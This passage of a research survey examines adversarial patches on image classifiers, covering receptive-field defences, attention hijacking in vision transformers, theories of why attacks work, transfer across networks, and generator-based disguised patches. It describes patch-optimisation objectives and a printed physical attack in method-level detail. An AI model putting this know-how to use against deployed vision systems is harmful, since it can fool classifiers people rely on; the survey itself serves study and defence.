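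In the main version of the network, each cell depends on a square 17 pixels wide, and the final grid has 26 by 26 cells, about 8 pixels apart. A patch that covers 3% of a 224-pixel photograph is about 39 pixels wide and can affect at most 7 by 7 of these cells, or 49 out of 676. This limit alone does not make the network secure. If the other 627 cells each added 10 to the true class, a patch could still change the prediction by adding about 128 to a wrong class in each cell it reached. But because the receptive fields are small, these large values all fall within a small, connected part of the grid, where they are easy to find.

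For each class, the PatchGuard defence sets negative local logits to zero, then finds and removes the window of cells that contributes most to that class. It predicts the class with the most evidence left. If a patch produces strong evidence for its target class, all of that evidence may therefore be removed, while weak evidence has little effect. Xiang and colleagues prove that the evidence left for the target class can't exceed the evidence from cells the patch doesn't affect. This lets them certify, for many photographs, that no square patch of a given size can change the prediction, whatever its content or position.

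A defense using small receptive fields certified 89.0% of ImageNette photographs against patches covering 1% of the image and 83.0% against patches covering 3%. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the figures were 32.3% and 19.7%. Small receptive fields also reduce accuracy on clean images. BagNet, which uses them, classified 56.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 76.1% for ResNet50, so information from wider regions helps ordinary classification even though it gives patches more influence.

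Xiang and colleagues tested the effect of removing a 6 by 6 block of cells at each possible position, and BagNet's average accuracy on the natural photographs in ImageNette fell only from 95.9% to 95.8%. Photographs usually contain evidence for the correct class in many places, while a patch concentrates its evidence in one.

Some networks also need stronger local responses than others to classify natural photographs. Capping the local logits at 5, which barely affected ResNet50, lowered the accuracy of a BagNet with 9-pixel regions from 92.5% to 73.8%. Xiang and colleagues explain that fewer cells favour the correct class in such a network, so those that do must contribute more. A strong local response therefore doesn't always indicate something unnatural in the image.

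### How a patch captures attention in a transformer

In a vision transformer, a patch can also influence the answer by changing how much weight the network gives to different parts of the image. In each self-attention layer, the network computes three vectors for every tile: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query $q_i$ of tile $i$ with the key $k_j$ of every tile $j$ and uses softmax to turn the results into weights:

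$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The new representation of tile $i$ is then based on the average of all the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$.

If an image has 196 tiles with equal comparison scores, each tile has a weight of about 0.5%. A patch that raises its own tile's score by 10 increases that tile's weight to about 99%, because $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. Since the patch can increase its own weight through attention, the value it supplies does not need to be especially large, whereas average pooling fixes the weight of each cell, so a patch has to produce a large feature vector.

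In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) examined when a small patch can outweigh the rest of the image. In trained transformers, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. If a patch moves a single key towards the cluster of queries, that key becomes the best match for most of them. Training makes this easier because it increases the weights used to calculate queries and keys, and larger weights amplify small changes. In the first layer of one standard transformer, a measure of the strength of these weights rose from 0.80 before training to about 61 afterwards.

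Standard patch optimisation makes little use of this weakness. Once the softmax gives nearly all the weight to a few tiles, small changes to the scores hardly affect the weights, so the gradient through the weights is close to zero. Lovisotto and colleagues found that it was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. They therefore added a term to the objective that directly raises the pre-softmax scores between the queries and the patch's key.

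They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, exactly one tile, in the top left corner. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the patch. The table shows the percentage of photographs that each network classified correctly. ViT is the original vision transformer, DeiT is a later version with a different training procedure, and T and B denote a tiny and a larger model.

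| Network | Share of image covered | No patch | Patch with ordinary objective | Patch with added attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.5% | 80.6 | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-T | 0.5% | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, larger images | 0.17% | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 0.17% | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

All the transformers did worse than ResNet50, even with the ordinary objective. The position of the patch probably contributed to this, since Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could have a larger effect on a convolutional network. The benefit of the attention term varied, and it made little difference to DeiT-B on larger images. A patch can also draw attention without this term, as a conventional patch did in work by Gu, Tresp and Qin that Lovisotto and colleagues cite.

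Lovisotto and colleagues' experiment with an object detector bears on Brown and colleagues' prediction. The detector, DETR, passes an image through a convolutional network and then through a transformer. In one version, a patch near the top left corner, covering less than 0.64% of the image, reduced the standard accuracy score from 54.4 to 2.1 out of 100. Lovisotto and colleagues left out detections that mostly overlapped with the patch, so the patch had suppressed the detection of objects elsewhere in the scene. They had optimised the patch to disrupt detection, and a toaster patch might behave differently. But the result shows that a patch can affect how a network processes the rest of the image, even when the network doesn't have to choose a single label.

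This patch also shows that it can be a mistake to read patches as pictures of features. Lovisotto and colleagues produced it by optimising only the attention in the first transformer layer, without reference to any class or to the detector's output, so the optimiser had no reason to include features of an object. A patch made to push a transformer towards a target class may mix patterns that count as evidence for the class with patterns that mainly increase the patch's weight.

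To limit this effect, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed a defence that restricts the attention tiles can receive. In *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers*, they found that attention and the representations of tiles in the early layers largely influence the classification. Patches remain a problem even for a transformer that Khanal and colleagues designed to resist them, which classified 79.8% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly but only 46.3% when four small patches were in the corners.

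### Strength and area

For convolutional networks with average pooling, the measurements support a modified version of the saliency hypothesis, in which a patch outweighs the rest of the image because it produces very large responses in a small area. This also helps explain why a photograph of a real toaster did much worse than an optimised patch of the same size. The photograph may contain the right features, but not strongly enough to outweigh everything around it.

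A patch can therefore display a feature at a strength that natural images may never reach. Suppose that a texture adds 153 to the target class in each of three cells in a patch, but only 15 per cell in a photograph. Three cells of the texture in a photograph would add 45, far too little to outweigh 460 for another class. If the texture covered 30 cells, it would add 450, and the remaining 19 cells would add only 190 for the other class at 10 each. Whether the feature determines how a photograph is classified could therefore depend on how much of the image it fills.

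The example assumes that the texture still counts towards the target class at natural strength, only less. This may not hold, because a texture that counts towards a class at extreme strength can count against it at natural strength. A researcher has to test a feature at natural strength to find out whether it matters there.

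## Is a patch a picture of what the network has learned?

If a patch outweighs the rest of a scene by producing very strong evidence in a small area, looking at the patch might show what the network counts as evidence. Researchers were already making pictures for this purpose, using feature visualisation. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues start from random noise and change the image in small gradient steps until it strongly excites a chosen part of a network, such as one neuron, a whole layer or the score of a class. Visualising a class is the most similar to making a patch, because both use gradients to raise a class score while the network's weights stay fixed. But the two procedures differ in ways that affect what the picture shows.

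### A patch and a class visualisation compared

In its simplest form, a visualisation of class $c$ is the whole image $I$ that maximises

$$S_c(I) - \lambda R(I)$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of the class, $R(I)$ is a penalty for looking unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. A patch maker instead maximises the average log-probability of the class over random scenes and placements.

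A visualisation fills the frame, so evidence for the class can be spread over the whole picture and no other object competes with it. A patch covers perhaps a twentieth or a tenth of the frame and has to outscore whatever else is there, which favours features that still work in a small area. Karmon and colleagues' volcano patch was weak, but a network may have learned the shape of a volcano perfectly well even if a patch can't show it.

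The patch maker also optimises a probability, whereas Olah and colleagues prefer to optimise the logit, which they found gave pictures of better visual quality. This may be because a probability can also rise when the other logits fall, although they mention that optimising through the softmax function may simply be harder.

Suppose a chrome texture raises the "toaster" logit by 10 and the "espresso maker" logit by 9.5, while a pair of slots raises "toaster" by 8 and leaves "espresso maker" unchanged. A visualisation of the toaster logit would favour chrome. But in a scene where "banana" has a logit of 6 and everything else is near zero, chrome gives "toaster" a probability of about 62%, because "espresso maker" takes most of the rest, while the slots give it about 88%. A patch optimised for probability therefore tends to show whatever separates the target from similar classes, and may leave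 out features the network strongly associates with the target.

A patch may contain patterns that count against a scene's original class as well as patterns that count for the target class. The balance depends on the scenes used to optimise it. Suppose the network initially gives the correct class a probability of 80% in every scene. If the scenes are drawn evenly from 1,000 classes, lowering the "bee" logit helps in only one scene in a thousand, so on average it helps about a thousandth as much as raising the target logit by the same amount. If every scene is a photograph of a bee, lowering the "bee" logit helps 80% as much. A universal patch, optimised on scenes from many classes, is therefore better evidence about its target class than a class-universal patch optimised only on bee scenes, which may consist largely of patterns that count against bees.

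Random transformations make the two methods more alike. Olah and colleagues shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step to suppress noise. Brown and colleagues transform their patches so that they work in different positions, but the effect on fine detail should be similar. When a patch shrinks, neighbouring pixels blend, so a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel averages out to grey.

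A single optimised picture may also show only part of what a network responds to. Olah and colleagues visualised a neuron that seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, since the picture contained eyes and downward-curving edges. They then optimised several pictures at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron evidently responded mostly to the texture of fur. It also responded to a real photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Someone who optimises only one toaster patch could similarly misjudge what the network responds to.

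### Where the fine pattern comes from

Some patches show parts of their target. The toaster patches are recognisable enough that the BBC wrote of "psychedelic toasters". Others, like the bee-to-fly patch, are mostly high-frequency patterns, in which colours change sharply over a pixel or two.

Visualisations have the same problem. When Olah and colleagues optimised images without any constraint, they got noise and nonsensical high-frequency patterns to which the network responded strongly. If they optimised for long enough, some of what the neuron detects tended to appear too, but the fine patterns dominated. They connect these patterns, which they say they don't fully understand, to adversarial examples.

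They think part of the cause is how convolutional networks shrink their grids. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall under the filter twice, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If all the filter's weights are equal and each position matters equally, the gradient at pixels 3 and 5 is twice as large as at their neighbours. Repeated steps along this gradient produce stripes, or a checkerboard in two dimensions. The filter's spacing would cause this pattern whatever photographs the network had been trained on.

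Constraints can remove the fine pattern, but they may also remove information. For example, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels also discourages real edges. Olah and colleagues place constraints on a spectrum from weak to strong. Weak constraints give pictures with little connection to how the network is used. Strong constraints give realistic pictures, but these can mislead because they may include things that merely accompany what the network responds to.

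Whether the pattern is safe to remove depends on what it is. It could be a real regularity in photographs, invisible to people, or an accident of one network's design and training. Researchers have debated this mainly for faint perturbations.

### Useful features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns are real features of the data. In their framework, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

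$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho$$

so it tends to be high for one class and low for the other. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$.

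For example, suppose that a measure of furriness has a usefulness of 0.9 for telling dogs from cars, and that a faint perturbation can change its value by at most 0.2. Its usefulness stays at 0.7 or more, so the feature is robust. A fine texture might have a usefulness of 0.6, but if the same perturbation can change its value by 2, its usefulness can fall to −1.4, and it then counts towards the wrong class. Both features help to classify ordinary photographs, and standard training rewards only accuracy, so nothing in it favours the furriness that people can see over the texture.

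To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they chose a target class, added a faint perturbation that made a standard network output that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, since a photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet.

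| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class and relabelled | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify photographs nobody has altered.

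The version with a fixed target class is the stronger test. When the targets are random, the visible features of the original photographs have no relation to the new labels, but the perturbation can add a very faint trace of the target class's visible features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a network could learn something from this trace. With fixed targets, all the dogs might be relabelled "cats", so a network that relied on visible features would learn to label dogs as cats and get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. An accuracy of 43.7% is hard to explain unless the network learned a good deal from the faint patterns in the perturbations.

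Ilyas and colleagues also argue that if a network depends on features people cannot see, a method that forces its explanations to look natural hides part of what the network uses. In that case, they say, we cannot expect explanations to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. If the same is true of patches, the unreadable pattern in a patch could be the part that most accurately shows what the network has learned.

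The argument doesn't automatically apply to patches, because whether a feature is robust depends on which changes are allowed. Ilyas and colleagues allowed only changes too small to draw a toaster on a photograph of a dog, whereas a patch maker can draw one by setting the patch's pixels to any colour. A patch can therefore also use features that are robust to small changes. If the optimiser still produces a fine pattern, either the pattern is more effective for its area or gradient steps reach it more easily, and we can't tell which from the finished patch.

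### Attacks that carry no useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks work without using any features of this kind. His example is changing a photograph of a dog so that a network classifies it as a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so following the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, and blueness is a real feature of the class. But the gradient also has a part that has nothing to do with planes and just happens to change this particular network's output.

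To isolate that part, he trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting points. He then looked for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimises

$$L(f, x', y_{target}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x', y)\right]$$

The first term measures how far the attacked network $f$ is from giving the target class. The second measures how far the other networks $f_i$ are, on average, from giving the correct class $y$. A real feature of planes would mislead all the networks and raise the second term, so the optimiser finds patterns that affect only $f$.

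Such patterns were easy to find. When each colour value could change by at most 8/255, the new attack fooled the network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the standard attack (99.6%). When Nakkiran tested the same images on a freshly trained network that had not been used to make them, the standard attack still produced the target class 52.1% of the time, but the new one did so only 0.8% of the time.

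Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed target classes. A network trained on standard attacks classified 23.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, while one trained on his attacks classified 2.5% correctly. The second network gave the shifted label to 75.9% of the test photographs, so it had learned the visible features with the shifted labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this comparison in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found accuracies of 33.4% for standard attacks and 7.8% for attacks of Nakkiran's kind.

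Nakkiran also built a problem in which, he argues, the data contain no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple weighted sum can classify them correctly even if an attacker changes each pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. Yet when he trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Fitting the wrong labels had evidently made it fragile, so we would learn nothing about the black and white images by attacking the finished network.

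The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nakkiran accepts that standard attacks find real features, and Ilyas and colleagues say in a footnote that attacks can have other causes. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make. They argue that fixing a network's accidental weaknesses won't make it robust as long as it also depends on fragile features of the data. They add that Nakkiran's images didn't transfer to other networks and that a new network trained on them learned nothing, which strengthens the link between transfer and real features.

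Nakkiran considers the definition of a non-robust feature empty, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that takes the same values on all real images and differs only on other inputs. How much weight networks give to the invisible features is also unsettled. Engstrom and colleagues report that networks trained on their fixed-target images followed the faint patterns more than the visible features. In Nakkiran's version of the experiment, the result depended on how he limited the perturbation. With a limit on each pixel, networks followed the visible features more, by 40.4% to 23.7%. With a limit on the total change, they followed the faint patterns more, by 33.2% to 27.3%.

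### Which kind is a patch likely to contain?

None of these experiments used patches, but Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds of attack are, and their results give some indication. For each attacked network, they trained four copies from different random starting points. They compared the copies' average output on the original image and on the altered one, and divided the difference by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 0 means the alteration affects only the attacked network. A value of 1 means the copies' output changes as much as it typically would between, say, a real dog and a real plane.

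When Crawford and colleagues limited the change to 3/255 per colour value on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small changes therefore seem to be enough to exploit accidental weaknesses, and when larger changes are allowed, ordinary gradient steps mostly find features that separately trained networks share. Patch pixels can change by far more than 8/255, which suggests that patches also rely mainly on shared features, although a large change to a few pixels may work differently from a small change to all of them.

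Crawford and colleagues found similar evidence when they applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to their finished attacks. Standard attacks still produced the target class 95.1% of the time. Attacks made to affect only one network did so 3.9% of the time, and the network returned to the correct answer in 85.7% of cases. Optimising a patch over random positions and rotations is therefore likely to discard such fragile patterns.

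On this evidence, the patches that Karmon and colleagues fitted to one photograph and one position are the least likely to show learned features, because they stopped working when moved by a single pixel. A universal patch that still works when rotated and rescaled is a better candidate. The checkerboard problem remains, though, since networks of similar design could share a weakness that comes from the spacing of their filters.

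### Interference between features

A more recent explanation concerns both the data and the network. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activity. In a space of 512 dimensions, at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. ResNet18 has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 numbers, so some directions must overlap. Researchers use the term superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions.

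Suppose feature $i$ has direction $v_i$, with length 1, and is active with strength $a_i$. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. In ordinary photographs few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. If three features that each overlap with "toaster" by 0.1 are active at strength 2, they add 0.6 to the reading for "toaster". An optimiser could instead activate 20 such features at strength 10, which would add 20. A person looking at the result might see bits of 20 unrelated things and no toaster.

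Stevinson and colleagues first tested this on small artificial networks that had to choose between $k$ classes using only $m$ internal dimensions. For these networks they could calculate the most effective perturbation from the overlaps. They ran a standard gradient attack and compared its direction with the calculated one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and a random perturbation averages 0. The agreement was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

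They also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer inserted before the final scores. An attack that made one of these networks classify a truck as a car also lowered the evidence for "horse" and raised it for "ship". For each attack, they measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted such side effects on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The network with two dimensions classified only 58.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, against 89.3% with ten, so the effect was strongest in a poor classifier. But in networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a common training penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions in effective use from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

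These main experiments all used faint perturbations of limited size. They show that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary. Interference might matter more for patches, which can produce much stronger responses than faint perturbations can, but that needs a separate test.

Interference would make a patch harder to interpret. The pattern would affect the target class in a repeatable way but might never help the network identify that class in a photograph, because photographs don't contain the same combination of features at the same strength. Olah and colleagues visualised a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars, which may be a related effect. Even if a patch shows part of a car, the network may not associate cars with the target class in a way that affects how it classifies ordinary pictures.

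### Testing a patch on unfamiliar networks

One way to rule out quirks of the network a patch was optimised on is to try the patch on other networks. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Maura Pintor and colleagues optimised ten patches on three networks together, each patch for a different target class, including "banana", "cup" and "electric guitar". Each patch is 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. They pasted each one into 5,000 test photographs with random rotations and shifts, and tested 127 networks. The table shows their results, as percentages, for the three networks used in the optimisation, three other standard networks, and three adversarially trained versions of ResNet50.

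| Network | Correct, no patch | Correct, with patch | Target class ranked first | Target class in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used in optimisation) | 56.2 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 50.4 |
| ResNet18 (used in optimisation) | 69.7 | 28.9 | 43.1 | 73.9 |
| SqueezeNet (used in optimisation) | 58.0 | 9.4 | 61.0 | 86.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 | 32.6 |
| MobileNet | 73.7 | 54.1 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
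| Inception-v3 | 69.6 | 41.2 | 10.6 | 31.7 |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 53.5–64.1 | 38.5–49.5 | 0.3–0.5 | 1.7–2.6 |

The patches were much less successful on unfamiliar networks, where they rarely put the target class first. The top-five figures are more informative about features. The target class was in the top five in nearly a third of cases on GoogLeNet and Inception-v3, compared with 0.5% for a class chosen at random. The patches evidently contained evidence for the target class in these networks, though usually not enough to outweigh the scene. Since the networks differ in design and were trained separately, the features they share most likely come from the ImageNet photographs.

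All six standard networks are convolutional, so some of the shared response could still come from common features of their design. MobileNet responded far less than the other two unfamiliar networks, so a researcher who had tested only MobileNet might have concluded that the patches mostly exploited quirks of the original three networks.

Transfer is also weaker evidence than it first seems, because interference can produce it too. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to networks learning similar fragile features from similar data. When they trained five network designs on their relabelled images, the designs that learned most were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often, which supports this explanation. But Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the data can lead separate networks to arrange their features in the same way, and so to have the same overlaps. In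 their artificial networks, attacks transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated and 98% when strong correlations fixed the arrangement.

A patch that works on many networks is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one network. It may contain a pattern that helps to identify toasters in photographs, or a combination of patterns that interferes with "toaster" in the same way in every network.

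### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to faint perturbations. At each step, an attack looks for the permitted change to each training image that does most damage, and the network's weights are then adjusted to classify the altered image correctly. In symbols, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L(x + \delta, y)\right]$$

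An adversarially trained network cannot depend much on features that a faint perturbation can reverse. If such features explain why attacks look like noise, attacks on this network should look more like the target class.

Ilyas and colleagues analyze a simplified problem in which each class is a cloud of points around an average. Suppose images have only two measurements. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. The second averages only 0.1 and −0.1, but its variance is 0.001, so classifying by it alone is hardly ever wrong. The best ordinary classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 100. An attack that follows the gradient therefore changes almost only the second measurement, where the difference between the classes is barely visible.

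Adversarial training in this problem has roughly the same effect as adding a constant to each variance. If the constant is 1, the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1. The attack then mainly changes the first measurement, where the two classes visibly differ.

Observations on real networks agree with this. Tsipras and colleagues, cited by Ilyas and colleagues, noticed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to look more meaningful, and Stevinson and colleagues list several later papers with similar findings. Crawford and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 image and changed it until a network's internal response to it matched the response to an image from another class. The result still looked like the starting image when they used a standard network, but appeared related to the other class when they used an adversarially trained one.

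Crawford and colleagues judged the images' readability themselves, without asking people who didn't know which network had produced each one. They also worked with whole images, so the result may not hold for patches. It is still reasonable evidence that training affects how readable an attack is, and that an unreadable patch need not mean its maker chose the wrong optimiser.

The patches in *ImageNet-Patch* almost never made the adversarially trained networks put the target class first, although accuracy on those networks fell by 13 to 15.5 percentage points. The patches probably depended heavily on finer patterns that adversarial training had taught the networks to ignore, since these networks should also have responded if the patches had worked mainly by showing recognisable bananas and cups. Other differences between the networks may have contributed, because one network trained on far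 more images, without adversarial training, put the target class first only 0.8% of the time.

A researcher could therefore make patches for an adversarially trained network, which might be easier to read but would show the features of a different network. In experiments by Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 94.1% to 87.8%. Some of that loss may come from no longer using patterns that were useful but fragile. A readable patch made on the adversarially trained network could leave out those patterns, which is a problem if the aim is to understand a standard classifier already in use.

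## How can a patch be made readable to people?

A researcher can make a patch more readable, without changing the network under study, by limiting what the optimiser can generate. At the NeurIPS conference in 2022, Casper and colleagues presented a method that makes patches with BigGAN, a neural network that generates pictures. The optimiser adjusts BigGAN's internal state instead of the patch's pixels, so it can produce only patches that BigGAN can generate. Their version of the bee-to-fly patch shows coloured circles, which are easy to describe.

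### Drawing with an image generator

BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these pictures from real photographs. BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, so it can generate pictures of many of the things that appear in the classifier's training photographs.

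The generator works roughly like a classifier in reverse. It starts with a small grid whose cells each hold a list of numbers, and enlarges the grid block by block until it is the size of a picture. A number in an early grid affects a whole area of the picture, so changing it may alter a texture or add part of an object. Casper and colleagues add a change $\delta$ to these internal numbers and keep the generator's weights fixed. At each optimization step, the gradient passes from the classifier back through the inserted patch and the generator to $\delta$.

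In the notation used above for Brown and colleagues' patches, the optimiser looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[-\log P_{\hat{y}}\big(A(x, \delta, t, l)\big) + L_{reg}\big(A(x, \delta, t, l)\big)\right]$$

where $A$ now generates the patch from $\delta$ before inserting it into the source image $x$. The first part is Brown and colleagues' score with its sign reversed. The second part, $L_{reg}$, penalises the patch for its appearance. If $p$ is the patch on its own, enlarged to the size of a full picture, the penalties are

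$$L_{reg} = \lambda_1 TV + \lambda_2 L_D(p) + \lambda_3 H\big(C'(p)\big) + \lambda_4 \log C'_{\hat{y}}(p)$$

and the $\lambda$ values set how much each one counts.

$TV$ is the total-variation penalty described earlier, which favours smooth patches. All the attacks include it, while the other three penalties are optional. $L_D$ is low when BigGAN's discriminator classifies the patch as a real photograph.

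$H$ is the entropy of the output of a second classifier $C'$, which measures how widely $C'$ spreads its confidence. The entropy is about 6.9 if $C'$ gives all 1,000 classes the same probability and 0 if it gives one class 100%. The penalty therefore favours patches that look like one definite thing, and which thing that is depends on the optimisation.

The last penalty discourages resemblance to the target, because the loss falls as $C'$ gives the enlarged patch a lower probability of being the target class. The logarithm of that probability is −0.69 at 50% and −6.9 at 0.1%.

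Casper and colleagues call a patch "disguised" if it looks like something recognizable other than its target. We learn little new from a toaster patch that looks like a toaster, but one that looks like something else might reveal a mistake the network would also make with real objects.

A disguised patch can make the attacked classifier respond to it as a toaster while $C'$ does not, because the attacked classifier processes the patch at a small size inside a scene and $C'$ processes it alone at full size. The two classifiers can also be different networks. Casper and colleagues used adversarially trained networks for $C'$ because the resulting patches were easier to interpret. The patch's appearance then depends partly on a second network with different features.

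### Patches, regions and generalised patches

Casper and colleagues insert the generated feature in three main ways. In one, the patch attack, they paste a square image from the generator into a photograph. They randomly vary the image's colour, blur, noise, rotation and perspective during training.

For a region attack, the source image must come from the generator. The optimiser replaces a square block of cells in one of the generator's grids, always in the same place, and the later layers generate the rest of the image around the change. The new feature can therefore blend into its surroundings, but it can't be moved to a photograph.

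A generalised patch gets around this. Casper and colleagues compare the generated picture before and after a region attack, smooth the differences, and cut out the 10% of pixels that changed most. The cut-out can have any shape, and they can paste it anywhere in any photograph. By default, the region and generalised-patch attacks change up to one eighth of the image, while a patch covers one sixteenth. Patch attacks were generally the most successful.

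### How well the readable patches work

Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the patch attack on a ResNet50 to find out what each part of the method contributes. The first used the generator and all three disguise penalties. The next four each left out one part: the generator, the discriminator penalty, the entropy penalty or the penalty for resembling the target. The sixth used the generator without the disguise penalties, and the seventh used neither, which made it Brown and colleagues' pixel-level method.

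For each version, the researchers generated universal patches for random target classes until 250 were successfully disguised, meaning that ResNet50 did not assign the patch to its target class when it was shown alone. They then measured each patch's average target-class confidence over 100 source images.

The pixel-level patches had the least effect on the classifier, and their rate of successful disguise was the third lowest. Natural pictures had almost no effect. Pieces cut from the centre of photographs of the target class gave an average confidence of 0.0018, compared with 0.0024 for whole photographs. Results within each version varied widely, largely because some target classes were much easier than others.

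Limiting the optimiser to pictures the generator can draw improved its results. A perfect pixel-level search would do at least as well at raising the target's probability, because any picture the generator can draw is also a set of pixels. All the versions used the same total-variation penalty and random transformations, and all started from a picture drawn by the generator. The generator must therefore have made good patches easier to find, or the selection must have favoured it.

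The comparison excluded every patch that ResNet50 classified as the target when the patch filled the frame, which may have removed some of the pixel-level method's strongest patches. We therefore can't conclude that ResNet50 responds more strongly to describable features than to fine patterns. The experiment does show that describable patches can have a large effect, which is what matters for using them to study a network.

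The patches also kept some of their effect in print. Casper and colleagues made 100 disguised patches, printed only the ten with the highest target-class confidence, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. ResNet50 had classified all nine objects correctly without a patch. The target class had a mean confidence of 0.312 over the 90 photographs, more than half of what the same patches achieved digitally. The standard deviation was 0.318, because the patches worked well in some photographs and hardly at all in others.

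Patches made without access to the attacked network were less reliable. Casper and colleagues optimised patches and generalised patches on seven networks together, including a vision transformer and two adversarially trained ResNet50s, and tested them on an ordinary ResNet50. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction reached a mean confidence above 0.1, about 100 times what an even spread over the classes would give. The paper shows the top five of 64 as examples. Two of the seven networks had the same design as the one tested, so this was an easier test of transfer than using a network with a different design from all seven.

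### What the generator leaves out and what it adds

A generator can mislead the reader of a patch in two ways. Suppose a classifier adds 10 to the target logit for a fine speckle, 3 for stripes and nothing for the colour red, but the generator can draw only red stripes or blue circles. The optimiser will produce red stripes. A reader could then wrongly conclude that red matters, and couldn't tell from the patch that the speckle has the strongest effect.

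Recolouring the stripes would expose the first mistake. The second is harder to discover because the patch contains no sign of the missing pattern, though comparing the patch with a pixel-level one might help.

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator to make whole images that strongly excite a chosen neuron. They argued that if an image made for the "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron has learned to respond to grass. But a generator that has learned from photographs of lawn mowers may draw grass around them whether or not the neuron responds to it. *Feature Visualization* (2017) warned that when a generator is used, it may be unclear what came from the network being studied and what came from the "prior", the generator's built-in assumptions about how pictures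 look.

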